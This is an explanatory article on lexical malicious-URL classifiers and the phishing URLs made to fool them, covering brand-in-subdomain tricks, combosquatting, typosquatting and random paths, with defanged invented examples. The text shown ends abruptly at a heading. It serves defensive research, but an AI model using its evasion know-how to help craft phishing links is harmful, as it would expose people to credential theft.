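# Crafted, generated and squatted URLs against malicious-URL classifiers

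## What does a malicious-URL classifier look at?

A malicious-URL classifier is a program that labels a web address, or URL (Uniform Resource Locator), as malicious or benign. Browsers and mail servers run classifiers on links before anyone opens them. Many malicious links lead to phishing pages, which imitate a bank or webmail login to collect passwords. Others deliver malware or spam. An older protection is the blocklist, a list of addresses that people have already reported. Blocklists miss new addresses that nobody has reported yet, which classifiers are meant to catch by generalising from past examples.

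Many malicious-URL classifiers are lexical, meaning they label a URL from its characters alone, without loading the page or looking anything up. The attacker chooses most of those characters. They can misspell a brand's name, pad the address with harmless-looking words, use a program to generate thousands of candidates, or register a domain built around the brand, which is called squatting. An adversarial URL is one that someone has written or altered so that a classifier mislabels it. How much freedom the attacker has depends on which part of the URL they change.

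### The parts of a URL

Take this invented phishing address:

`hxxp://paypal.com.check7[.]example/login/verify.php?id=4821`

Security writers use the spelling "hxxp" and the bracketed dot, a practice called defanging, to keep anyone from opening a link by accident. The ending .example is reserved for documentation, so no such site can exist. *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2020) gives a real example of the trick, `hxxp://paypal.com.igr2[.]ru/n`, which the reporting service OpenPhish had recently detected.

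| Part | In the sample | Who decides it | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | http | whoever runs the server | little or nothing |
| Subdomain | paypal.com | the holder of the registrable domain | nothing |
| Registrable domain | check7.example | the attacker, from the names still free | a new registration |
| Top-level domain | example | a registry; the attacker picks among those on sale | a new registration |
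| Path | /login/verify.php | whoever runs the server | nothing |
| Query | ?id=4821 | whoever runs the server or writes the link | nothing |

The registrable domain, at the right-hand end of a host name, is the part that someone must register and pay for. Whoever holds check7.example may put any labels in front of it, including a famous company's name, as in paypal.com.check7.example. A person reading from left to right sees "paypal.com" first and may stop there. Registration is cheap. The crafted domains tested in *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (Sabir, Babar and colleagues, 2022) had a median price of $11.99 a year. An attacker who breaks into somebody else's site pays no fee but must use that site's host name.

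The same labels in another order give `hxxp://check7.example.paypal[.]com/login/verify.php?id=4821`, an address only PayPal could publish. A classifier should separate the two URLs, but some kinds of model receive nearly the same input for both.

### Why filters start with the text

Speed is the usual reason. *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* (Li and Bawa, 2024) reports that Google's Safe Browsing service, which supplies the warnings in Chrome, assesses more than 10 billion URLs and files a day. It also reports that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, while the blocklist stored on a user's device used to refresh every 30 to 60 minutes. Other estimates are much longer. Sabir and colleagues cite a study in which the average phishing attack lasted 21 hours and was detected nine hours after the first victim's visit. Even in that case, the first victims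 visit the site before it is added to a blocklist.

By comparison, a URL's text is quick to process. Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud (2026), in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, extract their features from roughly sixty thousand URLs a second and need about 1.6 milliseconds to score a single one. Text is also safe to handle, whereas parsing a hostile page can execute the code in it. Once a site has gone offline, it yields no screenshot or HTML, but its address can still serve as a training example.

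Detectors that read the page have practical problems that string models avoid. Chrome's built-in detector combines URL features with page content and, since the early 2020s, with visual matching. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, tested it on 300 known phishing sites in May 2020, and 34% of them never reached the classifier. One cause was a 500-millisecond limit on extracting page features. They report a detection rate of 14% for the system. Because the detector is mixed, that figure is weak evidence about URL text alone, but it explains why designers still want to classify URLs quickly from the string.

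### What each kind of model receives

The oldest learned models receive a short list of measurements. For the sample URL, with its defanging undone, these might be its length (57 characters), the length of its host name (25), and its counts of dots (four), digits (five) and hyphens (none). Most lists add entropy, which measures how evenly a string's characters are distributed. It is calculated as H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the fraction of the string made up of character c. The sample's host name has an entropy of 3.53 bits per character. A host name of 25 different characters would have 4.64, and machine-generated names tend to be closer to that value. A conventional classifier, such as a set of decision trees, then learns which combinations of values were associated with phishing in past examples.

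PayPal's hypothetical address has the same length, dots, digits and entropy as the phishing one, because these measurements ignore order. Ismail and colleagues partly address this with 30 features that include how common the URL's characters are in popular domain names, how often addresses under each of 1,319 top-level domains are legitimate, and the number of single-character edits between the domain and a known brand. The last of these needs a stored table of brands, so it only loosely counts as judging from the string alone. They dropped two classic warning signs, a bare IP address as host and a double slash in the path, which contributed nothing to their model. Judging by the names of their ten most-used features, an attacker could change at least seven by editing the path or subdomain, without registering a new domain.

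Another method, the bag of words, splits the URL at its punctuation and records which words occur: http, paypal, com, check7, example, login, verify, php, id, 4821. Each distinct word in the training data gets one position in a long vector, set to 1 if the URL contains the word and 0 otherwise. *URLNet* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2018) counted 1,372,417 distinct words in a million URLs and 5,531,997 in five million. About 90% of the words in the smaller set occurred only once, so a model could learn almost nothing from them. A word that is missing from the training data, as "check7" probably is, contributes nothing. The two sample addresses contain the same words, so their vectors are identical.

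Keeping a separate dictionary for each part of the URL fixes that last problem. Chromium (2011), the open-source project behind Google Chrome, defines its URL features this way in an older revision of its phishing code. For the phishing sample, it would record "example" as the registrar-controlled suffix, "check7" as the domain, "paypal" and "com" as other host words, and "login", "verify" and "php" as path words. For PayPal's own address, the domain would be "paypal". The code leaves out query parameters.

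Character n-grams help a classifier handle words it didn't see in training. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters, so with n = 3 the label "check7" becomes che, hec, eck and ck7, most of which will have appeared in training inside other words. There are also far fewer distinct n-grams than distinct words. In Le and colleagues' data, the number of three-character features taken from domain names rose only from 54,368 to 58,154 when the training set grew fivefold.

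Neural networks don't need a hand-made dictionary. *eXpose* (Saxe and Berlin, 2017) gives its model the raw string, fixed at 200 positions. Each of the 87 characters valid in a URL has its own vector of 32 numbers, which the network adjusts during training, so a URL enters as a grid of 200 by 32. Our sample fills the last 57 rows, and the first 143 are padding. Filters two to five characters wide then slide along the grid. Each filter responds to a family of similar fragments, which Saxe and Berlin compare to approximate n-gram matching. The network adds up each filter's responses over the whole string and passes the 1,024 totals to ordinary layers that output a probability. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 5 to 10% more than models with manual features, across URLs, file paths and Windows registry keys.

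Because the filters are narrow and the model sums their output, it keeps track of character order only over short distances. For such a network, the phishing address and PayPal's differ in a few windows where labels join, such as `ple/l` against `com/l` around the slash that ends the host name. eXpose also replaces any character outside its alphabet with the letter x, and it cuts off the beginning of any URL longer than 200 characters, where the host name is. Saxe and Berlin chose 200 because about 95% of their strings fit within it, which is sensible for URLs written without the limit in mind.

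A long short-term memory network (LSTM) starts from the same character vectors but processes them one at a time and keeps a running summary, so characters near the start can in principle affect how it treats a character near the end. *GuardSec* (2026), a paper on a fraud-detection platform for Africa, credits LSTMs with showing that raw character sequences could replace hand-made features. LSTMs are slower to train than filter networks because each step needs the result of the previous one.

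URLNet, by Le and colleagues, processes a URL as both characters and words. Its character branch resembles eXpose, with an input of 200 characters, an alphabet of 96 symbols and filters three to six characters wide, but it drops the end of a long URL. The word branch takes up to 200 words and counts each punctuation mark as a word. In that branch, `paypal . com . check7 .`, a brand's domain followed by another label, is only six words long. The same string is 18 characters long, too long for any of the character filters to cover. If a word is too rare to have its own vector, the network builds one from the word's characters.

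Le and colleagues trained on five million URLs and tested on ten million later ones, all from VirusTotal, a service that checks links against dozens of blocklists. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the neural model URLNet detected 71.6% of the malicious URLs, while the best of the older word-based models detected 31.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the gap nearly disappeared, with detection rates of 82.5% and 82.2%.

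Transformers, the design behind today's language models, take word pieces as input. *URLTran* (Maneriker, Stokes and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank's login address, in which one tokenizer splits "bankofamerica" into "bank", "of", "ame" and "rica", and "login" into "log" and "in". Two banks' addresses therefore share the piece "bank", whereas a whole-word model would treat their names as unrelated. Each piece enters the model as a vector, along with its position. Each layer recomputes every vector as a weighted mixture of all the others, so "paypal" at the front of a URL can interact directly with whatever comes just before the first slash of the path. A final layer computes the URL's score from one summary vector. Before training on labelled URLs, the model can train on unlabelled ones by predicting hidden pieces.

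On browsing data from Microsoft, URLTran detected 86.8% of phishing URLs at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, compared with 71.2% for URLNet. Later work scaled up pre-training. *Continuous Multi-Task Pre-training for Malicious URL Detection and Webpage Classification*, a 2024 paper, introduced URLBERT, a transformer pre-trained on 3 billion unlabelled URLs.

Older models are still in use. The deployed URL engine of Ismail and colleagues (June 2026) uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Dubey's *Phishing Detection System* (2025) takes 60% of the final score from a character network and 40% from boosted trees on 36 engineered features. Al Faisal's *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Phishing Detection with Transformer-Based Semantic Features* (2025) combines hand-made lexical features with the output of a transformer and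 reports 99.86% accuracy. *Explainable Machine Learning for Phishing Detection on Heterogeneous Datasets with MCP-Enabled Deployment* (2026) still compares classical, ensemble, deep and transformer models. The survey *From Past to Present* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds large language models to the list of current methods.

Working systems also combine the string model with other checks. A Chromium test file from 2012, still in the code base in November 2025, checks that the classifier's features include the URL's suffix. It also tests a switch that makes the browser extract only visual features. Ismail and colleagues apply fixed rules before running their trees. One rule flags any URL with one of twenty brand names in its subdomain, and it would stop our sample before any learned model ran, provided PayPal is on the list. For links that users submit, they set the trees' score to zero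 and rely on threat-intelligence lookups and a second model that uses host features for the verdict. No model of the string can help when the fraud is in the message itself and the link looks ordinary. *AURA* (2026), a paper on email threats, attributes this limit to every URL-only method.

### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can go wrong in two ways, and a single accuracy figure hides which. These are the counts that Ismail and colleagues published for their best model (not the one they deployed) on 44,896 URLs it had never met in training:

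| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious URLs | 24,542 | 59 |
| Benign URLs | 20 | 20,275 |

The miss rate is the share of malicious URLs that the classifier labels benign (59 of 24,601, or 0.24%). The false-alarm rate is the share of benign URLs that it labels malicious (20 of 20,295, or 0.10%). Papers often give the detection rate, which is 100% minus the miss rate. The model outputs a score, and an operator sets the threshold it must reach to trigger a warning. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

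The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) puts all four cells into one number. Write TP and TN for the correct malicious and benign labels, FP for false alarms and FN for misses. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It ranges from −1 for a classifier that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right, and 0 means no better than chance. The table gives 0.996.

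That score belongs to a test set in which more than half the URLs were phishing. Ismail and colleagues put the share in real incoming mail at about 1%. If the two error rates stayed the same at that share, the MCC would drop to about 0.95 and one warning in eleven would be false. Maneriker and colleagues found a much lower share in Microsoft's browsing data, roughly one phishing URL in 50,000. There, URLTran set to a 0.01% false-positive rate would catch 868 of every 1,000 phishing URLs but raise about 5,000 false alarms. About six warnings in seven would be wrong, which is why researchers care about differences of hundredths of a percent in the false-positive rate.

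### What the attacker knows

Attacks on classifiers differ in how much the attacker is assumed to know. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) defines a black-box attacker as one who can only submit inputs and read the resulting labels. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, typically of which features the classifier uses or how confident it was. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and even its training settings, and can compute which change would move the score most. The paper adds a transparent-box attacker, who also knows the defences.

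They consider white-box knowledge rare in practice. That is true of models kept on a company's own servers, but less so of models shipped with a product. Chrome downloads its detection models to the user's machine, and Pourmohamad and colleagues extracted the built-in classifier by analysing the public source code and watching it run. Even when a model is secret, an attacker can train a stand-in and practise on that, because URLs that fool one model often fool others. Sabir and colleagues point to a 2019 flaw in Proofpoint's commercial mail filter that let outsiders copy the scoring model and then craft messages that passed the original. However, cloud services may charge for each query used to probe a black-box model, and a burst of queries from one machine looks suspicious.

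An attack must also produce a working URL. Some published attacks change only the list of measurements, for example by changing the length from 57 to 40, and never produce a URL with those values. Rosenberg and colleagues regard such attacks as mostly hypothetical. A crafted URL is realizable if its syntax is valid, someone can register or host it, and it still serves the attacker's purpose.

Training a classifier is therefore a different problem from attacking one. The developer collects URLs u₁ … uₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ and picks the function f that makes the fewest mistakes on them. The attacker needs one realizable URL u for which f(u) is "benign", and it can be unlike any in the collection. The function learns whatever separates the malicious URLs from the benign ones in that collection, including accidental differences. Ismail and colleagues describe a model that had trained mostly on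 addresses beginning with "www" and labelled plain google.com as phishing. Adding "www" to a phishing URL is free and would presumably make that model more likely to label it benign. Signals from outside the string, such as a domain's age, are harder to change, but looking them up takes time. Attackers can do a lot by changing the string alone. When Sabir and colleagues ran 50 classifiers on URLs crafted without any knowledge of the models, the median MCC fell from 0.92 to 0.02.

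## How do criminals build real phishing URLs?

A phishing page has to be hosted on a web server. The attacker can break into someone else's website and put the page there, register a new domain, or open a free account with a web-hosting service. That choice determines the registrable domain. The attacker can then add a brand's name before or after it, send each victim a slightly different path, or hide the whole address behind a short link. A few attackers use the server's IP address instead of a domain name. The examples below are invented.

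| Construction | Example | Who controls the registrable domain |
|---|---|---|
| Page planted on a compromised site | `hxxps://oakfield-dentist[.]example/news/` | an honest business |
| Domain registered for the attack | `hxxps://parcel-refund[.]example/` | the attacker |
| Subdomain at a free host | `hxxps://wallet-claim.freepages[.]example/` | the hosting company |
| Brand in the subdomain of an unrelated domain | `hxxps://paypal.com.check7[.]example/` | usually the attacker |
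| Brand in the path of an unrelated domain | `hxxps://oakfield-dentist[.]example/paypal/` | the attacker or a hacked business |
| Raw IP address | `hxxp://203.0.113[.]24/login/` | nobody, as there is no domain |
| Short link | `hxxps://short[.]example/7Kq2x` | the shortening service |
| Fresh random path for each victim | `hxxps://parcel-refund[.]example/t/9f3Zk1QvB` | any of the above |

Attackers combine these techniques. A short link can lead to a random path on a hacked site, and a link to a genuine address can redirect to a malicious one. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes a campaign that delivered malware through nested email files, calendar invitations and a Microsoft authentication redirect.

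Garera and colleagues published an early taxonomy of phishing URLs in 2007, with four types: an IP address as the host, a brand name in the path of another domain, a brand name at the start of a long host name, and a misspelled or unrelated domain. It had no separate type for free hosting accounts, which now host roughly a tenth of reported attacks.

### Hacked or registered?

Attackers own most phishing domains. *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025), an annual study by the consulting firm Interisle, covers 1,542,922 domains reported for phishing between May 2024 and April 2025. It classes 77% of them as maliciously registered, meaning a criminal acquired the domain for the attack. For the following year, *Phishing Activity* (2026), from the Cybercrime Information Center, where Interisle posts its statistics, puts the share at 74% (2,295,824 of 3,103,438 domains).

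These figures cover only reported pages, and users cannot always report phishing. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from an industry group that collects phishing emails, says that some mail systems stop users from forwarding these emails because they look harmful. The counts also depend heavily on which lists are used. Interisle's *Research Methodology* reports that the firm found 299,369 phishing domains in November 2025, while the NetBeacon Institute, which uses fewer lists, found 28,076.

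The split between hacked and maliciously registered domains is a guess, because researchers can rarely see who registered a domain or why. Interisle looks for three signs of a malicious registration: a blocklist added the domain within 90 days of its registration; the name contains a brand, a misspelled brand or a lure word such as "login"; or there is evidence of common control, such as a batch of similar names from one registrar. It treats every other phishing domain as compromised (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026, *Phishing Landscape 2026*). So if a criminal buys a plain-looking name and waits four months before using it, Interisle counts the domain as compromised.

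Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, rely even more on the domain name. They studied about 690,000 phishing domains, most of them from APWG, after removing popular sites and hosting platforms. They classed a domain as maliciously registered if it contained a brand, resembled a misspelled brand, looked random, or belonged to a batch of similar names. They classed the rest as compromised. To check the method, they examined 1,000 of the domains classed as malicious, and 72.3% had no history in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. This supports the malicious labels but doesn't measure how many attackers' domains were wrongly classed as compromised.

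*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) uses the opposite default. It classifies a domain as attacker-created unless the domain was at least three years old or ranked among the 500,000 most popular, in which case it counts as compromised. The study covers 1.52 million domains that first appeared on VirusTotal between January and May 2026 and that at least five scanning engines had flagged. Under this rule, a hacked two-year-old website outside the top 500,000 would be counted as attacker-created.

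| Source | Sample | Attacker-registered | If no rule applies, the domain counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | phishing, July 2021 to October 2024 | 66% | compromised |
| Interisle | phishing, May 2024 to April 2025 | 77% | compromised |
| Cybercrime Information Center | phishing, May 2025 to April 2026 | 74% | compromised |
| Cybercrime Information Center | phishing, May to July 2026 | 81% | compromised |
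| Mashood and Nabeel | all malicious domains, January to May 2026 | 89% | attacker-registered |

That default, and the malware and scam domains in the sample, probably inflated the 89% considerably. Three-quarters is a reasonable working figure for phishing over the past two years, but the share varies over time and by target. The Cybercrime Information Center puts it at 64% for November 2025 to January 2026 and 80% for the three months after that. In Lim and colleagues' data, attackers had registered 90% of the domains that imitated the US Postal Service (USPS) but only 51% of those that imitated Microsoft.

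Hacked sites are the harder group for a lexical classifier to detect. The dentist's domain in the first table is a legitimate name chosen by its legitimate owner. If the attacker calls the planted page `/news/`, nothing in the URL indicates phishing. A folder named after a bank does give the classifier a clue, though bank names also appear in the paths of news articles and help pages.

### Borrowed addresses

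Free hosts and site builders give each customer a subdomain on a domain the company owns. In the year to April 2026, 432,990 of 4,251,720 reported phishing attacks (10%) used such a subdomain. The share in the latest quarter was 7%. It is hard to tell whether the annual share has fallen since the year before. Interisle's 2025 report counted 256,026 such attacks (13%), but the newer tables give 202,585 for the same twelve months, which would be 10%.

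A single company can change the total considerably. Interisle's count for Google's services fell from 258,347 attacks to 30,703 in a year, mostly because of a drop on its Blogger platform, while the count for Webflow, a website builder, rose from 3,067 to 33,418. Domain counts don't reflect any of this activity, because Interisle counts a host's domain once however many phishing pages its customers put there.

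Vercel, a hosting company for developers, builds a customer's subdomain from their project name, so a phisher only has to choose a suitable name. Interisle lists `hxxps://v3-pancakeswap.vercel[.]app`, which targeted users of a cryptocurrency exchange, and `hxxps://challenge-captcha-ten-10.vercel[.]app`, which contains no brand name. Both addresses end in Vercel's genuine domain, which thousands of honest developers share. Strutt and Piscitello say that businesses implicitly trust URLs on such hosts, including pages.dev and windows.net. Only the label before the host's domain can reveal the phishing page. "Pancakeswap" on a general-purpose host is a useful clue, although fans and developers of the exchange might use it too. "Challenge-captcha-ten-10" is less useful because it could easily be the name of a student's exercise.

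Some phishing pages are stored on the InterPlanetary File System, a network in which volunteers' computers store and share files. Ordinary browsers can open these files through gateways, at URLs that contain a content identifier, a long string of letters and digits computed from the file. The identifier looks equally meaningless whether the file is a fake login page or a holiday photograph. Interisle found 7,898 phishing attacks of this kind in its 2025 data, about 0.4% of the total. Gateway operators can block files by checking their exact identifiers against a shared denylist, without judging how the strings look.

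### Brand names and random names

Most phishing domains don't contain the name of the company they imitate. Interisle found an exact brand name in 137,860 of its 1,542,922 domains, or 8.9%. "USPS" was the most common, appearing in 32,353. The count excludes misspelled names. It also excludes names in subdomains and paths, which Interisle calls frequent but doesn't measure.

Mashood and Nabeel arrive at a similar figure, 8.4% of attacker-created domains, by searching for 7,154 brand names taken from popular websites. Their search misses some brands and overcounts others. It skips names shorter than four characters, such as DHL, and attributes 5,900 domains to the computer-accessory maker Logitech because they contain "logi", which also appears in "login" and "logistics".

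Lim and colleagues report a figure four times as high, 35.9%. They searched subdomains as well as domains for the 1,000 brands most targeted in their own data. Their figure is therefore closer to the share of whole host names that contain a brand, while the two lower figures cover only the domains attackers register. Even by their count, almost two-thirds of phishing domains had no correctly spelled brand in the host name. Some of these contained misspelled brands, which count as typosquatting.

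A well-known brand name in front of someone else's domain is one of the best signs of phishing in a URL string. Legitimate companies rarely have a reason to put one complete domain name in front of another, as in `paypal.com.check7[.]example`. The word "paypal" alone as a subdomain is weaker evidence, because helpdesk and survey software companies often give each client a subdomain with the client's name. To use either clue, a classifier has to recognize the brand name and determine that the domain doesn't belong to the brand.

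No list of brands is complete. Ismail and colleagues' fixed rule covers twenty brands, whereas phishers attacked 3,375 in the year to April 2026. Half of the 941 brands in APWG's second-quarter report suffered five attacks or fewer. But attacks concentrate on famous brands, and the 200 most-targeted accounted for 90% of the domains in Lim and colleagues' data. A list of moderate length would therefore cover the most common targets but would not protect the customers of a small regional bank.

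Some campaigns imitate a service instead of a company. Interisle identified 37,000 domains containing strings such as "EZpass" and "SunPass" that scammers had used to send American drivers fake toll bills. It considers that an undercount, since the scammers also used domains without those strings.

Other attackers generate the names with a script. Interisle estimates that at least 37% of phishing domains came from bulk registrations, which it defines as ten or more blocklisted domains registered through one registrar, each less than ten minutes after the last. Mashood and Nabeel report 77.9%, but they require only five malicious domains from the same registrar on the same day. At a busy registrar, five unrelated criminals could meet that condition by chance.

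The scripts tend to produce domain names made of random characters or dictionary words run together. On one day in March 2025, the registrar Dynadot received bulk registrations for 5,131 domains that later appeared on blocklists. They included five-letter names such as `dczwg[.]pet`, five-digit names such as `86468[.]wtf`, and names of 16 hexadecimal characters such as `a831df6dc1e3321b[.]com`.

A person can see that a random name like "a831df6dc1e3321b" is odd, but a simple measure such as entropy may miss it. Its entropy is 3.28 bits per character, while that of "oakfield-dentist", which also has 16 characters, is 3.50. A model that treated high entropy as a warning sign would therefore rate the ordinary name as more suspicious. Entropy works poorly on strings this short because they have too few characters. Character n-grams do better because runs like "1df" and "df6" are rare in ordinary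 names. But such runs are common in the machine-made host names of legitimate cloud services, so a random name is evidence of automation more than of crime.

Lim and colleagues class 28.2% of their domains as random-looking. After setting aside brands and misspellings, they put a domain in this class if its name contained no English word. A Turkish bakery's hacked domain could meet that definition, so the figure probably includes some names that are meaningful in other languages.

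### Numbers, short links and one-off paths

Current figures are missing for the share of phishing URLs that use raw IP addresses, short links or paths sent to only one victim. The Cybercrime Information Center's key statistics cover domains, registrars, hosting networks and subdomain resellers, but none of these three constructions. The academic counts start from domain names, so they exclude IP addresses.

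A raw IP address is a strong clue in an email that claims to come from a bank. It is a weaker clue elsewhere, since people use IP addresses to open their routers, printers and test servers. Interisle notes that users expect domain names and become suspicious of bare numbers, which gives phishers a reason to avoid them. That may be why the feature contributed nothing to the model of Ismail and colleagues, since a classifier gains little from a clue that hardly any phishing URLs contain.

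A short link gives the classifier only the name of a shortening service and a code. The destination is stored in the service's database, and similar codes can lead to unrelated sites: `7Kq2x` might lead to a restaurant menu and `7Kq2y` to a fake bank. Following the link would reveal the destination, but that requires a lookup, and the classifier would then be judging a different URL.

Criminals use one-off paths to defeat blocklists that store complete addresses. If every victim's link ends in a new random token, the address that one victim reports will never match the address that the next one receives. Lim and colleagues' sources contained 2,294,267 URLs on 765,910 domains, or about three per domain. This ratio is weak evidence of how common the tactic is, because a feed contains only the links that people reported. The token is nearly useless to a lexical classifier as evidence for or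 against phishing, because links for password resets, newsletters and parcel tracking use similar ones. Any evidence has to come from the host name.

### Where the string cannot decide

A lexical classifier always gives the same label to the same string. Suppose the dentist's `/news/` page gets 1,000 visits from links in a month, 40 of them while a planted phishing page is there. Labelling the URL benign misses the phishing page on 40 visits, while labelling it malicious raises 960 false alarms. If p(u) is the share of visits to a URL u that meet a malicious page, the best possible label for u is wrong on a share min(p(u), 1 − p(u)) of visits, which is 4% here. More training data can help a model find the better label, but it can't reduce that 4%.

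The same URL can be harmful to some visitors and harmless to others at the same time. Lim and colleagues found phishing sites that changed language according to the visitor's location, and they point out that an attacker can show a harmless page to visitors from places that security scanners use.

Two strings don't have to be identical for this problem to arise. The evidence in a string comes down to how much more often attackers produce it, or something like it, than honest people do:

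odds that u is malicious = P(u | malicious) / P(u | benign) × odds before seeing u

Suppose, as an invented example, that a complete brand domain followed by more labels appears in one phishing URL in 20 and one benign URL in a million, a ratio of 50,000. In Microsoft's browsing data, where Maneriker and colleagues found roughly one phishing URL in 50,000, that clue alone would raise the odds of phishing to about even. In a mail stream with 1% phishing, it would raise them to about 500 to 1. For a plain path on an honest small business's domain, the ratio is close to 1, so the odds barely change.

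If phishing and legitimate URLs within some group follow the same distribution, a lexical classifier flags the same fraction of both at any threshold. For example, a classifier that flags one in 1,000 legitimate small-business pages will catch about one in 1,000 of the phishing pages carefully planted among them. If such URLs made up a fifth of all phishing, no lexical classifier with a low false-alarm rate on that group could detect much more than 80% of phishing, even if it caught all other phishing URLs.

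The share of real phishing URLs that are indistinguishable from benign ones is unknown. Compromised domains made up 19% to 36% of the total in the Cybercrime Information Center's recent quarters, but many pages planted on them have a brand name or some other oddity in the path. Some URLs on free hosts and some short links also look benign. URLTran missed only about 13% of the phishing URLs in Microsoft's browsing data while raising very few false alarms, which suggests that at most about 13% of them were indistinguishable from benign URLs. This assumes that the model classified URLs by their general form. A model can also memorise a hacked site's host name from its training data and so act as a blocklist.

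An operator can sometimes accept the false alarms. A company whose staff never need pages on a particular free host can block the whole host, so the missing evidence no longer matters. A browser with billions of users can't block all of Vercel or GitHub, let alone every small business's website.

Attackers who use an ambiguous address give up the reassuring brand name. Interisle suggests that this loss is often small, because many people can't pick out the domain name in a URL and some never look at the URL at all.

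## How do typosquatting and combosquatting get past string models?

A typosquatter registers a domain that misspells a brand's name, while a combosquatter registers one that joins the correctly spelled name to other words. A string model can miss both because a misspelled brand resembles a small company's name, and the correct spelling also appears in thousands of legitimate URLs.

The table lists ten squats derived from example.com, a domain reserved for documentation. The last column gives the number of single-character edits between "example" and the label the attacker registers.

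| Family | Squat | How it differs | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | `exmple[.]com` | a letter is missing | 1 |
| Repetition | `exaample[.]com` | a letter appears twice | 1 |
| Swap | `examlpe[.]com` | two neighbouring letters change places | 1 |
| Adjacent key | `ezample[.]com` | z is next to x on the keyboard | 1 |
| Bit flip | `examqle[.]com` | one bit turns p (1110000) into q (1110001) | 1 |
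| Missing dot | `wwwexample[.]com` | the dot after "www" is missing | 3 |
| Sound-alike | `eggsample[.]com` | it sounds like the original | 3 |
| Changed top-level domain | `example[.]shop` | only the ending differs | 0 |
| Brand plus word | `example-login[.]com` | the brand is intact, with a word added | 6 |
| Brand as subdomain | `example.com.check7[.]example` | the attacker registers only "check7" | 7 |

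Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic letter in a Latin name, form another family with problems of its own.

A typosquatter can wait for someone to type paypa[.]com by mistake. Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that nobody types the eight extra characters of paypal-members[.]com by accident. A combosquatter therefore usually has to send people a link. Bit-flip domains don't depend on human error, because a memory fault can make a computer look up the wrong name.

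### Counting edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one name into another. In the Levenshtein version, a change can insert, delete or replace a character. Studies of typosquatting often use the Damerau-Levenshtein version, which also counts a swap of two neighbouring characters as one change.

Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of one name and the first j characters of the other. Turning i characters into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

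D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

Here c is 0 if character i of the first name equals character j of the second, and 1 otherwise. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or replacement. The Damerau version adds a fourth term, D(i−2, j−2) + 1, for places where characters i−1 and i of the first name appear in reverse order at positions j−1 and j of the second.

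For "example" (down the side) and "exmple" (across the top), the calculation gives:

| | start | e | x | m | p | l | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| x | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| p | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| l | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| e | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

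The first two letters match, so the distance stays at 0. Deleting the "a" turns "exa" into "ex" and raises the distance to 1. The remaining letters all match, so the distance stays at 1 along the diagonal to the bottom right corner, which gives the edit distance between the two full names. A filter that flags every name one edit away from "example" would catch this squat and four others in the first table.

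A check for domains within a few edits of a brand name would miss the combosquat "example-login". It contains the brand intact, so its distance from "example" is the number of added characters, which is six. Kintis and colleagues found a campaign in which attackers registered eight variations on one theme, from activatemycrbankofamerica[.]com to activatemycreditcardbankofamerica[.]com. Those names are 12 to 20 edits away from the bank's.

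Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At two edits, the filter starts to flag "ample", "sample" and "trample". At three, it catches "eggsample", but also flags "simple", "temple" and "maple". Kintis and colleagues report that half of all combosquats add at most eight characters, so a filter would need a threshold of eight to catch that half. But the distance between two names never exceeds the length of the longer one, so at that threshold every name of up to eight characters would count as a squat of "example", including "youtube" and "facebook".

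### Why the string looks ordinary

A lexical classifier without a table of brands can't calculate these distances, so it scores the name using patterns from its training data. The word "exmple" probably isn't in a bag-of-words model's vocabulary, so it adds nothing to the score. A model that uses three-character n-grams splits it into exm, xmp, mpl and ple, two of which also occur in "example". None of these fragments is alarming. Missing vowels aren't a reliable sign either, since Flickr and Tumblr are genuine companies. To recognise the squat, the model must have learned how the brand spells its name and that near misses are suspicious.

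A combosquat gives the model every fragment of the brand's name. If the training data contains many of the brand's own URLs, the model may even treat those fragments as evidence that the address is safe. It would have to learn that a brand name such as "example" indicates safety only when it is the whole label just before the top-level domain. A bag of words that ignores position can't represent that rule.

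The words added to brand names in combosquats often do little to show that a URL is malicious. The most common ones that Kintis and colleagues found were "free", "online", "code", "store" and "sale", all of which legitimate shops use too. "Login", a familiar lure, wasn't in the top twenty. The added words also tend to fit the brand's line of business, such as "vote" and "elect" with political names.

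### Most typosquats show advertisements

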